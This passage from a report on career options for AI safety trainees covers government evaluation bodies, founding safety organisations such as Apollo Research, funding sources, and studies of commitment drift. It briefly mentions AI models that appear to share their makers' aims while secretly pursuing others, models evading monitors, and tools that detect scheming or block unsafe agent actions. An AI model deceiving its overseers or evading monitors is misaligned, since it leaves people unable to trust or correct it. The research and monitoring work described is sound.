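Righetti combined historical cases, expert estimates and forecasts to estimate how AI could affect the risk of someone deliberately causing an epidemic. In one scenario, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six specialists and five superforecasters reached similar median estimates, though all were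 very uncertain. Officials can weigh even an uncertain estimate of deaths against the cost of a safeguard.

Other GovAI researchers forecast how many models would exceed various thresholds of training computation up to 2028. Legislators can use those forecasts to estimate how many models a proposed law would cover. GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 people in 2025, and it planned to expand by another 25% to 50% in 2026, which is rapid growth but would add only four to nine jobs.

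GovAI has the best published record of where policy fellows go. About 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. The rest are mostly in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields. GovAI counts technical AI safety among those other fields, so the share in safety work of any kind could be higher than 60%. Governance jobs can also be at companies and think tanks, so the 60% doesn't measure how many enter government. Recent fellows have gone to AISI, the Institute for Law and AI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and alumni destinations in 2025 included the US Senate.

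GovAI is hard to get into. Applications nearly doubled from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025, and GovAI gives the number of fellows as 74 in one place and 81 in another. That is one fellow for every 220 to 240 applications, compared with about one offer for every 18 applicants in the summer 2026 round of MATS. Some people may apply to several rounds, and many applications may be weak, but a technical trainee can't treat GovAI as a safe second choice.

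GovAI's one-year research scholars can sometimes go on secondment, working temporarily for another organisation while keeping their original job. GovAI staff have done secondments at Britain's former technology department and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A secondment lets people try government before applying for a permanent job, but GovAI had only 15 scholars in 2025, and not all of them went on secondment. For trainees who can't leave a job or a PhD, GovAI has also run a part-time, 12-week online policy course, which 16 people completed in 2025.

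### What a technical person can change

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that research there "translates unusually directly into policy and action", and describes frequent access to very senior officials who want to understand AI. Irving was encouraging people to apply, especially people who could direct research, so a junior engineer can probably expect less access.

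The AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to have direct access to the prime minister. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and split the week between Downing Street and the institute (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). In November 2026, AISI wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). This access gives technical staff a chance to influence decisions, though it doesn't show how often ministers follow their advice.

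AISI can test several frontier models before release. American companies also submit models to CAISSI, a centre at NIST, but only voluntarily. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers among the centre's main tasks. It also says the centre should guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. A researcher there can find that a model is dangerous and warn other officials, but the job would not suit someone who hopes to write strict rules for AI companies.

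### Politics and reorganisation

The American centre's leadership has been unstable over the past year. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead it, and dropped Burns within days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* gives Burns's ties to Anthropic as the reason. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department said only that it had decided to go in another direction. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

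Burns was to be the public head of the centre, so the case doesn't show that a junior scientist with an Anthropic fellowship would be treated the same way. But the centre isn't authorised by statute, so an administration can more easily change its leaders and purpose, and anyone who joins could be doing a different job a year later.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, which suggests employees can't speak freely about their work. Critics fear political appointees could change or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring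 the centre more attention and money.

The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress began asking why. The halt doesn't seem to have been complete or permanent. NIST has since issued guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, open for comment until February 2027. Guidance is useful to other evaluators, but it can't replace test results for particular American models. By Habryka's test, which favours jobs that help others understand AI, a post at the centre is worth much less if its findings stay inside government.

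In Britain, Burnham's government abolished AISI's parent department in the summer of 2026. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that ministers admitted in September that parts of the department still had nowhere to go. Computer Weekly quotes Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, as saying that such a change takes 12 months, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models". AISI has kept its access to the prime minister, so it may have suffered less than the rest of the department.

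Slow purchasing is a more ordinary frustration. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, says federal procurement rules make it hard to adopt the latest AI tools quickly. An evaluator who waits months for software may be testing a model that its maker has already replaced. Slow purchasing is less of a reason to avoid government work in Britain, because AISI promises its researchers ample computing power.

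### Moving between government and companies

People move between AI companies and government in both directions. Leung went from OpenAI to AISI and became its vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Nitarshan Rajkumar helped found the institute and left the civil service in August 2024 after two years as a policy adviser, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports. By November 2025 Rajkumar was working on international policy at Anthropic. Irving has left AISI's staff but still advises it.

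These are prominent people, and nobody seems to have published figures on how many ordinary technical staff return to research or join AI companies. GovAI could at least count these moves among its own fellows, because it has built a database of its alumni's careers.

Critics worry that officials will go easy on a company they used to work for or hope to join. They have a similar concern about staff connected to a company through a shared funder. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, a senior adviser in the Biden White House, used a little-known law to bring in staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic.

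A shared funder doesn't show that anyone acted on a company's behalf, since people who worry about AI may favour the same rules for their own reasons. But the criticism could apply to many safety trainees. Coefficient Giving funds both MATS and GovAI, and its co-founder is married to Anthropic's president. A fellow from either programme who joins a government office should expect questions about these ties, even if they have never worked for an AI company.

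The main reply is that governments need people who know how frontier models work, and most of that knowledge is inside the companies. A government that refused to hire anyone with company experience would have to rely more on what the companies told it. Dropping Burns removed one possible conflict of interest, but by November the centre had no permanent director.

This is a good argument for hiring former company staff, but a weaker one for letting officials judge a company they hope to join. Governments can reduce these conflicts of interest by making new staff sell their shares, keeping them out of decisions about former employers, and requiring them to wait before joining a company they have tested. The waiting period would make a government job less useful to trainees as a step towards a safety team, and would make recruitment harder for institutes that already pay about half as much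 as the companies they test.

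## Founding a new organisation

Graduates who can't find a safety job can try to create one. A new organisation employs its founders and, if it grows, other people, so founding could ease the shortage of jobs instead of only changing who gets them. But founding takes rarer abilities than a junior research post, and many who have those abilities could also get a safety job.

According to MATS, 10% of its alumni have co-founded an AI safety start-up that is still active, and alumni have founded more than 30 initiatives. The 10% is around 60 people, or about two founders per initiative if the two figures cover the same projects.

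### How Apollo Research began

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is probably the best-known organisation to come out of a training programme. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, began safety research in 2022 alongside a PhD in machine learning, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He paused the PhD and joined MATS that winter, in a cohort of 58 fellows. He came to think the biggest problem was models that seem to share their makers' aims while secretly pursuing others, and that nobody was building tests for this.

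Marius Hobbhahn met people to work with at MATS. In MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*, he says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because founders have to know and trust each other. The fellows could see what everyone else was working on and find out whom they liked working with, without committing to anything. MATS uses his statement to promote itself, but the explanation is convincing, because someone doing research alone has few chances to try working with a potential co-founder.

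Apollo launched in London in May 2023 with a team of eight, many of whom had worked together before. According to Apollo's launch announcement, it had enough money to start but needed another $1.4 million for its first year. A grant of $1,535,480 followed in June, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023). (Open Philanthropy is now Coefficient Giving.)

Setting up a charity takes time, so Apollo began under the legal status of an existing one, the research organisation Rethink Priorities. As Apollo's fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities held its money and helped with administration. Apollo planned to leave after 6 to 12 months but was still separating in January 2026, more than two and a half years after the launch.

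Apollo Research grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. Apollo Research (2024) reported that by its first anniversary it had money from seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts. Fundraising took up far more of its leaders' time than they had expected. Some people it wanted to hire or keep went into industry because Apollo couldn't make firm offers quickly enough or match the pay. It hired five more people in the next six months and tested OpenAI's o1 model before release, but its leaders were still spending a lot of time on fundraising, according to Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024).

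In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a public purpose as well as profit. Apollo Research (2026) argued that a non-profit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its research and tests. Apollo raised a seed round, a young company's first major investment, led by the venture capital firm 50Y. The new company bought the non-profit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm.

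By mid-2026 Apollo Research's staff page listed about 37 people, including three of the original eight. The organisation had an office in San Francisco and was opening another in Washington. Its product, Watcher, lets companies monitor their AI coding agents and block unsafe actions, according to *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026).

### Smaller organisations and field-building projects

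Jesse Hoogland, who was in the same MATS cohort as Hobbhahn, became interested in how AI systems develop during training and helped organise two conferences on the subject. According to MATS, the research agenda that came out of them led to Timaeus, which Hoogland now runs. Open Philanthropy gave Timaeus two grants totalling $1,557,000.

Two more recent organisations came out of Apart Research, which runs hackathons and a fellowship. Cameron Tice founded Geodesic Research, which studies the safety of chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Zainab Ali Majid moved from digital forensics to founding Asymmetric Security, using technical experience from an Apart fellowship. Apart Research presents both as success stories, so they don't show how often its participants succeed as founders.

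Field-building projects recruit, train or connect people who work on AI risk, and they can start with very few resources. MATS began as a side project of full-time Stanford students. Ryan Kidd, a fellow in its pilot, sent one of the organisers a document explaining how he would improve the programme. They invited him to join them, and he has helped lead MATS since late 2022. Recent graduates know their programme's faults well, so gaps in field-building are easier for them to notice than gaps in research.

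### Who pays for new organisations

Founders usually need a small grant before they can ask for a large one. EA Funds defends its own small grants on these grounds, arguing that funders can give large sums only to organisations that somebody has already helped to start. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the online funding platform Manifund lets individual grantmakers decide independently and can pay within days. New non-profits can also apply to a donor network run by the incubator Catalyze Impact, described in its *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*.

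The largest sums come from Coefficient Giving. Its *Project Tailwind* is a call for people to found ambitious safety initiatives, and the funder wants them to pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries. Companies also fund some work. The industry-backed AI Safety Fund gave Apollo one of 11 grants in a recent round to build monitors that detect scheming, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

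| Funder | What it pays for | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyze's donor network | New non-profits, mostly from its own incubator | About $50,000 to $300,000 |
| AI Safety Fund | Research projects | Over $5 million between 11 grantees |
| Project Tailwind, seed | Founding teams, for 18 to 36 months | $2 million to $20 million |
| Project Tailwind, scale | Exceptional teams or established organisations | $20 million to over $200 million |

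For-profit safety companies can also sell shares. Juniper Ventures, which invests in companies that try to make AI safer, joined Apollo's seed round. Halcyon Futures makes both grants and investments. Venture capital firms far outnumber large donors, but they expect the company to sell something eventually.

Well-known founders can get money quickly. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician and Fields Medal winner, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. Coefficient Giving also says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it is particularly interested in founders who now work at frontier AI companies. An unplaced graduate has neither advantage and will probably have to start with the smaller funders.

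### Incubators and the MATS founding track

MATS opened a track for founders and field-builders in its autumn 2026 cohort. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* describes a fellowship in which people build and launch something new, with regular advice from founders, chief executives or investors. The cohort finished on 4 December, so nobody knows yet what the track's fellows will achieve. The track will run again in January.

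Fellows' work depends heavily on their mentor. One mentor, who offers space at BlueDot's office, expects fellows to spend a week or two choosing a project and the rest of the time carrying it out, with at least two half-hour meetings a week. Halcyon lets product founders arrive with rough ideas but expects them to build something. Its field-building fellows match people in Halcyon's database with the companies it supports. Eleos, a non-profit concerned with the welfare of AI systems, wants help with its own events and operations. Halcyon's field-building fellowship and the one at Eleos are more like temporary jobs than founding, which may suit someone who wants to learn how an organisation works first.

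Some mentors also want experience that few recent students have. One asks for people who have, for example, spent five years at a top consultancy, held an early job at a start-up that grew successfully, or run a fellowship.

Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs a six-month residency for founders at a later stage. It gives three to six teams desks, advice and introductions. It takes no equity and provides no funding, and it expects most teams to have some funding already. Applicants must have decided what to build and tested the plan with people who know the subject.

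Catalyze Impact has worked with founders at an earlier stage. Its pilot, in London in the winter of 2024–25, involved eleven new organisations, and it reported that "a number of" them had already received initial funding. Their fundraising targets ranged from $50,000 to $1.5 million. It would now be useful to know how many of the eleven still exist and how many people they employ.

### The Generator Residency

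Kairos and Constellation created the Generator Residency because they think AI safety is short of generalists, people who can recruit, run programmes, manage projects or found organisations. They based this view on their own hiring and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They say research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applicants but only five or fewer who are qualified. Both organisations train generalists, so they benefit if others believe this, but other employers could easily contradict the claim if it were badly wrong.

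Twenty-seven residents came to Berkeley for three months in the summer of 2026. They were to spend the first few weeks developing a proposal and the rest carrying it out, with a mentor and a project budget. Kairos and Constellation hoped that some projects would become organisations and that existing organisations would take over others.

Many of the projects were events. Two residents organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals thinking of moving into AI safety. Another pair planned an eight-day introduction to policy careers in Washington for 15 technical people. A third event was a weekend on AI safety for 40 leading debaters, half of them national champions.

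Other residents built tools or worked for someone else. One developed Talent Commons, a directory where programmes share information about consenting applicants and participants for employers to search. Kairos, Constellation and MATS were helping with a pilot. Another worked mostly on recruitment as chief of staff to Jeff Alstott, who was starting an organisation. Two helped the AI Futures Project publish a scenario and then moved on to separate projects.

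By the end of the summer, the residency had produced plenty of useful work but few obvious new employers. Some of the events may grow into permanent programmes. Kairos and Constellation hope to place most job-seeking residents in full-time posts within a year, but the outcome won't be known until August 2027.

### Bergal's argument for founding

Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, argues that many of the extra people large safety organisations are hiring could found a leading field-building organisation, or help set its strategy as an early employee, and would achieve more by doing so. Bergal's examples of these employers include METR, Apollo, GovAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams.

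The argument is that someone who persuades an equally able friend to spend a career on AI safety adds about as much as they would by spending their own career on it, so if persuading the friend takes little time, it is the better use of that time. Bergal supports this with the survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which 60% named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team funded among the four main influences on their careers. Several prominent people also said that workshops, student groups or fellowships had brought them into the field.

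This is reasonable evidence that field-building changes careers, but it doesn't show that METR's next few hires would be good at it. Bergal presents that part as an intuition and acknowledges having no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was enthusiastic about field-building and thought that any of these hires who could found an organisation should seriously consider it, but didn't know how many could.

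In the winter of 2023–24, MATS mentors thought that 16% of 56 fellows (nine people) could found a safety research organisation within a year, while 41% (about 23 people) could get an offer from a safety team at an AI company. These were guesses, and they may not apply to founding a training programme, which takes different skills from leading research. MATS accepted only 15% of applicants that winter, so the share of potential founders is probably lower among graduates of less selective programmes.

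The nine potential founders were probably among the most employable fellows. Bergal's advice is likewise aimed at people a large organisation would hire. Unplaced graduates could still benefit if those people followed that advice, because each would leave a vacancy for someone else.

### How many jobs founding could create

In 2023, soon after starting Apollo, Hobbhahn argued for more organisations. While hiring, he had seen many more good candidates than Apollo could take, and he guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. He thought little would be lost even if more than half of the new organisations failed, because many of their staff would otherwise have done no safety work.

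Open Philanthropy was more cautious at the time. Ajeya Cotra, who led its technical safety grants, replied that new organisations with young founders often ran into complications that academic projects and career grants didn't. Another reader thought most people capable of founding an organisation would do more good as managers at existing ones. Hobbhahn answered that a founder can often build a team faster and can pursue an agenda that no existing organisation wants.

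If 25 of every 100 graduates don't work in safety, as is the case among MATS's pre-2026 alumni, new organisations with a combined staff of 25 would create enough jobs for all of them. The new organisations could hire either unplaced graduates or people from other safety organisations, who would leave vacancies behind, but hiring someone from outside the field doesn't help.

The table assumes that each organisation has two founders, both from training programmes.

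| Extra organisations that survive, per 100 graduates | Hires each must make | Hires if half come from outside the field |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 11 | 21 |
| 1 | 23 | 46 |

MATS alumni have founded about five initiatives per 100 people, but the 75% who work in safety already include those founders and many of their staff. The first row would therefore require MATS alumni to found organisations at twice the present rate. The middle row requires a lower rate, but each organisation would need 13 people, or 23 if half its hires came from outside.

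Epoch, which studies trends in AI, had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time, in the year it was founded. Apollo had 15 full-time staff after one year and about 37 after three. But these are two of the more successful examples. At two organisations per 100 graduates, the roughly 2,000 research fellows of 2026 would need 40 new organisations to survive and reach Epoch's size, and the following year's graduates would need another 40.

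Money is also a limit. An organisation has to pay for computing, pensions, insurance, visas and an office as well as salaries, as Apollo's team pointed out on Manifund's *Apollo Research* page. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, 500 new jobs would cost $125 million a year, which is most of what Bergal's whole team gave away in 2025. At this rate, the smallest Tailwind grant would employ four people for two years, and the largest seed grant would employ 40.

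The jobs would also be new only if the money wouldn't otherwise have paid for hiring at existing organisations. This may be true now. Kairos and Constellation expect funding to grow, and think funders already spend less than they could because there are too few people to run projects. If they are right, a capable founder creates jobs that more money alone would not.

Founding could therefore help with the shortage of jobs, but mostly through a few unusually able people who hire the rest. Joining a new organisation early would be more realistic for most unplaced graduates. Those willing to do recruitment or run events might face far less competition than applicants for research posts.

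### How new organisations fail

Counts of successful founders are a poor guide to the risk, because MATS counts only start-ups that are still active. Nobody seems to have published how many have closed. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, which tried to help people start organisations, no longer exists. Redwood Research survived, but after trying to grow fairly quickly, it decided by 2023 to become smaller again.

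Inexperience is a danger, since a researcher who has never managed anyone can become responsible for a dozen people within a year. Apollo had a stronger team than most, but it still took on projects that were too ambitious and had no official advisers for its first nine months. It also kept its interpretability work private for six months, for fear of speeding up AI, and found that the lack of outside feedback did more harm than it had expected. A founder can avoid some of these mistakes by recruiting advisers at the start. One Generator resident interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety, found that new managers typically received no training, and designed a series of workshops for them.

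Founders can also duplicate each other's work. At least three Generator residents were working on ways to match people with jobs or projects. Some overlap is useful while nobody knows which version will work, and Apollo's founders defended having several independent evaluators even if they all used similar methods. But employers are unlikely to keep three talent directories up to date.

Many new organisations depend on one funder. When Epoch published its 2022 report, all $1.96 million of its funding had come from Open Philanthropy. If that funder changes its priorities, all the staff may lose their jobs at once, including people who left a secure post to join. Apollo spread its fundraising more widely and tries to keep at least six months' running costs in reserve. The reserve gives staff some warning, though many graduates take longer than six months to find another safety job.

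Selling products reduces this dependence but can change what the organisation does. In 2023 Apollo was considering becoming a company but worried about "potentially misaligned incentives", and said that ideally donors or governments would pay for all its work. Three years later it had investors and a product, Watcher, which deals with immediate problems such as coding agents leaking secrets. Apollo hopes the same methods will help control more dangerous systems, but customers may care only about the immediate problems. Apollo also looks for customers among companies at the frontier of AI agents, which could include developers whose models it tests.

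Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for an independent "mission director", who can put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The other two directors can presumably outvote him. Apollo will add a second such seat if the board grows to six. A graduate considering a job at a safety company could ask what share of its staff work on research that no customer has requested.

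### Insurance for founders who fail

Fear that they couldn't return to an ordinary career may discourage good founders. A reader of Bergal's argument suggested that funders insure founders against this. If a founder they had chosen failed and couldn't find another decent job, the funder would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. The reader expected most people to claim for only a few months, because funders would choose people other employers also wanted.

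The most a single founder could claim is between $120,000 and $300,000. If half of founders failed and claimed for six months each, the average cost would be $6,000 to $15,000 per founder. For two founders, that is at most 1.5% of the smallest Tailwind grant.

The scheme would be cheap mainly because it would insure people who hardly need it. A graduate who founds an organisation after a year of rejections is more likely to need the full five years. The funder would also have to decide what counts as a decent job. Someone who turned down ordinary software work while waiting for another safety post might be showing commitment or using the insurance to fund a longer search.

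## Whether commitment lasts in a job outside safety

Many graduates who take a job outside safety intend to come back once they have more experience or savings. That plan works only if they still want to do safety work several years later, and no study has followed safety trainees into such jobs to see whether they do. The nearest evidence comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. It suggests that between a tenth and a half of committed people become less involved within five years, and that those with close ties to others who share their aims are the least likely to do so.

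Value drift is a lasting weakening or change in the motives that brought someone into the field. Because motives are hard to observe, researchers usually measure a drop-out rate instead, which is the share of a group that, after a stated time, has left both the community and the work it considers high-impact.

### Four changes that look alike

If a former MATS fellow now writes billing software at an AI company and has stopped going to safety events, an outsider can't easily tell why.

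The fellow's motives may have weakened. *Law Student Idealism and Job Choice* (Erlanger, Cahill and colleagues, 1996) retells the story of a Harvard law student who disapproved of corporate law and wanted to work on health care for the elderly. Late in her third year, she told a researcher that she was going to Wall Street and couldn't imagine anything better.

Or the fellow may have changed their mind about AI for good reasons. An engineer who expected models to evade their monitors might spend two years watching the monitors catch them, and reasonably conclude that the danger is smaller than they thought. That engineer may still care just as much about preventing disasters.

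Some people keep their motives but stop acting on them. In a discussion under *Empirical data on value drift* (2018), its author, Joey Savoie, mentions people who have to leave a place with a large community because they lose their visa. A job offer abroad could bring such a person back, but it would not bring back the student who now prefers Wall Street.

Finally, the fellow may still be contributing without anyone noticing. One of Savoie's readers wrote that after she had a baby, people in the movement kept assuming she no longer cared about having a large impact. Nobody asked the child's father whether he wanted to stay at home. She also worried about missing opportunities, because people pass them on informally to those they think are interested. Wrongly assuming that someone has drifted can therefore help push them out.

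### Rates in effective altruism

Savoie counted how many of 38 people were still as committed after five years. All had been involved for at least six months and had taken some action, such as working for one of the movement's organisations or pledging to donate. Sixteen had been giving about half their income or making a comparable commitment, and nine still were. The other 22 had made a commitment comparable to giving a tenth, and eight had kept it. In total, 21 of the 38 (55%) had become less committed, which Savoie rounds to 50%. Most of the people Savoie talked to had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic.

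These were personal contacts, and Savoie tended to stay friends with the more dedicated ones, so the true figure could be higher. But the count includes people who cut back without leaving. Savoie later estimated that about three-quarters of those who left the more committed group had only moved to the less committed one, which would mean about two of the sixteen dropped out completely.

In 2020 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours gathered more samples and found lower dropout rates among people with closer ties to the movement. Six years after a 2014 retreat, about 10 (14%) of the 69 people on its list had dropped out, but only one of the 24 speakers had. Todd guessed that over five years, 10% of the most engaged and socially connected people would become less involved, compared with 20% of a wider core of about 2,000 people and 40% of those who had pledged to donate but had little other contact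 with the movement.

A reader then combined the samples statistically and got an average five-year drop-out rate of 23%, with a 90% interval from 5% to 41%. Todd objected that the groups were too different to combine. The reader replied that the method allows for such differences, so 23% is an average of many rates and may not match the rate in any particular group. The reader also separated highly engaged people from the rest. In one version, the drop-out rate was 7% for the highly engaged and 38% for everyone else, though the samples were too small for much confidence in either number.

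If a share *D* of a group leaves over five years at a constant yearly rate, that rate is 1 − (1 − *D*)^(1/5), and the share remaining after *t* years is (1 − *D*)^(*t*/5).

| Five-year rate | Where it comes from | Yearly rate | Remaining after two years | Remaining after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Low end of the reader's interval | 1% | 98% | 92% |
| 10% | Todd's guess for the most engaged | 2% | 96% | 84% |
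| 23% | The reader's average | 5% | 90% | 66% |
| 41% | High end of the reader's interval | 10% | 81% | 43% |
| 50% | Savoie's contacts | 13% | 76% | 33% |

Savoie's and Todd's rates include people who became less involved, while the reader's rates cover only those who dropped out. The rows aren't strictly comparable, but the table suggests that the length of a detour matters as much as the drift rate. A group that drifts at Savoie's rate for two years keeps more of its members than one that drifts at the reader's average rate for eight years.

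Someone who plans to spend eight years building career capital should allow for the chance that they won't want to use it for safety. To make up for that chance, their later safety work would have to be worth about 1.5 times as much as the work they could do now at the 23% rate, and three times as much at the 50% rate. For a two-year detour, the figures are 1.1 and 1.3.

But people probably don't leave at a steady rate. Todd thought most left early, and guessed that the rate in years five to ten would be 50% to 75% of the rate in the first five. If so, about 70% of the group in the 23% row would remain after eight years, slightly more than the table shows.

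The low rates are a poor guide to whether someone in an outside job will stay committed. Twenty of the 24 retreat speakers worked for effective altruism organisations in 2020, so their jobs gave them colleagues who shared their aims and a daily reason to stay involved, both of which an engineer at a bank lacks. However, someone can leave the movement and continue to work on AI safety, and many people in AI safety never belonged to it.

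All of these figures are also old. Todd noted in 2020 that the movement had not yet been through a major scandal. One came in November 2022 with the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was among the movement's largest donors. The Centre for Effective Altruism reports that engagement with its programmes fell moderately during 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20% to 25% in a year. The Centre's figures are totals, so newcomers could account for the growth even if earlier members kept leaving.

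### What could weaken commitment

For an undergraduate thesis, Marisa Jurczyk interviewed 18 people in effective altruism about why they or others had drifted away from the movement or might do so. Fifteen said that losing their connection to the community could make them leave, for instance if they moved to a city without a local group. Two who worked for organisations aligned with the movement said that losing their job might have the same effect, and a trainee who finds no safety role is in a similar position.

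Three of the 18 felt they had drifted. One blamed a conflict with other members, another blamed burnout, and the third blamed both burnout and moving away. None had left the movement entirely. Jurczyk asked participants to refer people who had withdrawn, but only two of those referred agreed to an interview, and both were still substantially involved. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what committed people fear than of why people leave.

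Colleagues can affect whether a trainee stays committed to safety. Someone at a bank may go months without talking to anyone about AI risk and gradually stop thinking about it. The subject comes up more often at a frontier company, but an engineer on a pretraining team also hears from people they like and respect, every day, why the next model matters. Those conversations may give the engineer reasons to think their work is good for the world.

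Pay creates a similar pressure. Twelve of Jurczyk's interviewees mentioned competing values, including family and personal comfort. A high salary makes it easier to take on living costs that a charity's salary can't cover. Equity may also affect what people believe. An employee whose shares will pay for a house has a reason to find arguments for slowing AI down unconvincing, even if they never consciously think about the money. No study has measured this effect among AI company staff.

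Savoie found that starting work, moving, marrying and having children were large factors in whether many people stayed committed. Many fellows are in their twenties and will go through several of these changes in the next decade whatever job they take. If someone loses interest in safety during those years at an AI company, the same might have happened at a non-profit, so the company may not be the cause.

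A job's influence is also hard to separate from the traits of the people who choose it. All three people in Jurczyk's study who had drifted were earning to give, but none linked the drift to their career. Well-paid work may have weakened their ties to the community, or people with weaker ties may be more likely to choose such work.

### Law students who meant to serve the public

Researchers have studied this problem more carefully in American law schools, where many students arrive wanting to represent poor people or work for a cause, then take jobs at commercial firms. The State Bar of California's *Public Interest Drift* reports a 2019 survey that included 416 students who had started law school intending to do public-interest work. By the time of the survey, 49% had changed their plans. Among those in their third year or later, 57% had, a faster decline than any of the rates from effective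 altruism.

Some trainees may never have been firmly committed to safety. *From Idealists to Hired Guns* (Bliss, 2018) draws on repeated interviews with students at an elite law school. According to *Drifting Law Students*, a summary of the same research, 18 of the 66 participants first said they wanted public-interest jobs but took internships at large firms in their second year. Bliss found that these students' early commitments were genuine but vague, and that a year of classes did little to change this. They then applied to firms tentatively, partly because the firms recruited earlier and seemed a safe option.

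The job interviews had more effect. To get an offer, students had to explain enthusiastically why they wanted to work at a large firm, and some began to believe their own explanations. One said that telling someone "this is what I am" creates a new person. But many still thought of themselves as sellouts, or said they would return to public-interest work after a few years at a firm.

Self-selection and influence both mattered for these students. Their vague commitment made it easy to apply, and applying changed how they saw themselves. An unplaced graduate who interviews for a product job faces the same pressure, because interviewers will ask why they are excited about the product.

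Few lawyers seem to return to public-interest work as these students planned. Bliss cites a national survey in which 7.2% of lawyers who began at the largest firms were in public-interest settings in their twelfth year of practice. Some lawyers who began at those firms never wanted such work, so the share may be higher among those who did. Erlanger and colleagues followed the University of Wisconsin's law class of 1976. Of 117 graduates who began outside legal aid, public defence and non-profits, only two had moved into those fields nine years later.

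But most of the graduates who started in public-interest jobs also left them. Nine years later, 14 of the 17 were in another kind of job. Two were at larger firms, and four worked in government or education, where they may still have been serving the public. The numbers are small, but they suggest that comparisons between trainees in outside jobs and those in safety jobs shouldn't assume that everyone in a safety job stays.

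The Wisconsin students' activities before law school predicted their first job better than how strongly they said they wanted public-interest work. Among those with at least some interest, 35% of the 40 who had joined political demonstrations at college took a public-interest job, compared with none of the 23 who hadn't. This suggests that a good part of a job's apparent effect on people comes from differences between them before they start it.

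The evidence on money is mixed. In the California survey, 71% of students who had changed their plans said they needed to earn more because of their debts. The State Bar's statistical model gives a 49% chance of drifting for a student with $125,000 of debt and 39% for one with none, so cancelling everyone's debt would not prevent most of the drift. Bliss points to earlier research suggesting that students often use debt to justify the decision afterwards.

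### What two years in a job can do

The law studies can't show how much a job changes people, because the students chose their jobs. Dobbie and Fryer (2015), in *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, avoided much of this problem by studying Teach For America, which recruits university graduates to teach for two years in poor areas of the United States. From 2007 the programme gave each applicant a single score and used a cut-off to decide whom to admit. Interviewers didn't know the cut-off when they scored applicants, so those just above it should have been very similar to those just below.

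The programme made participants 36.5 percentage points more likely to work in a school a year after their service ended, and 43.3 points more likely to work in education of any kind. They were also 35.5 points more likely to believe that the achievement gap between groups of pupils is solvable.

Only 31.2% of these applicants answered the survey, although Dobbie and Fryer found no sign that participants and near-misses responded at different rates. They also couldn't separate the effect of the programme from the effect of becoming a teacher. For earlier applicants they had to use a less direct method, but the results were in the same direction and suggested that the effects last.

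The study shows that a job can change both what people believe and what they do next. It didn't test whether two years on a pretraining team would make someone keener on building powerful AI, though that is plausible. Some of the effect on careers may only mean that teachers can easily get another job in education. The study is better evidence of what graduates miss when they don't get a safety job. Near-miss applicants to Teach For America cared enough to apply, but they were much less likely than those who were accepted to be working in education a few years later. People who narrowly miss a safety job may lose touch with the field in the same way, even if nothing about their new job discourages an interest in safety.

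### Testimony from AI companies

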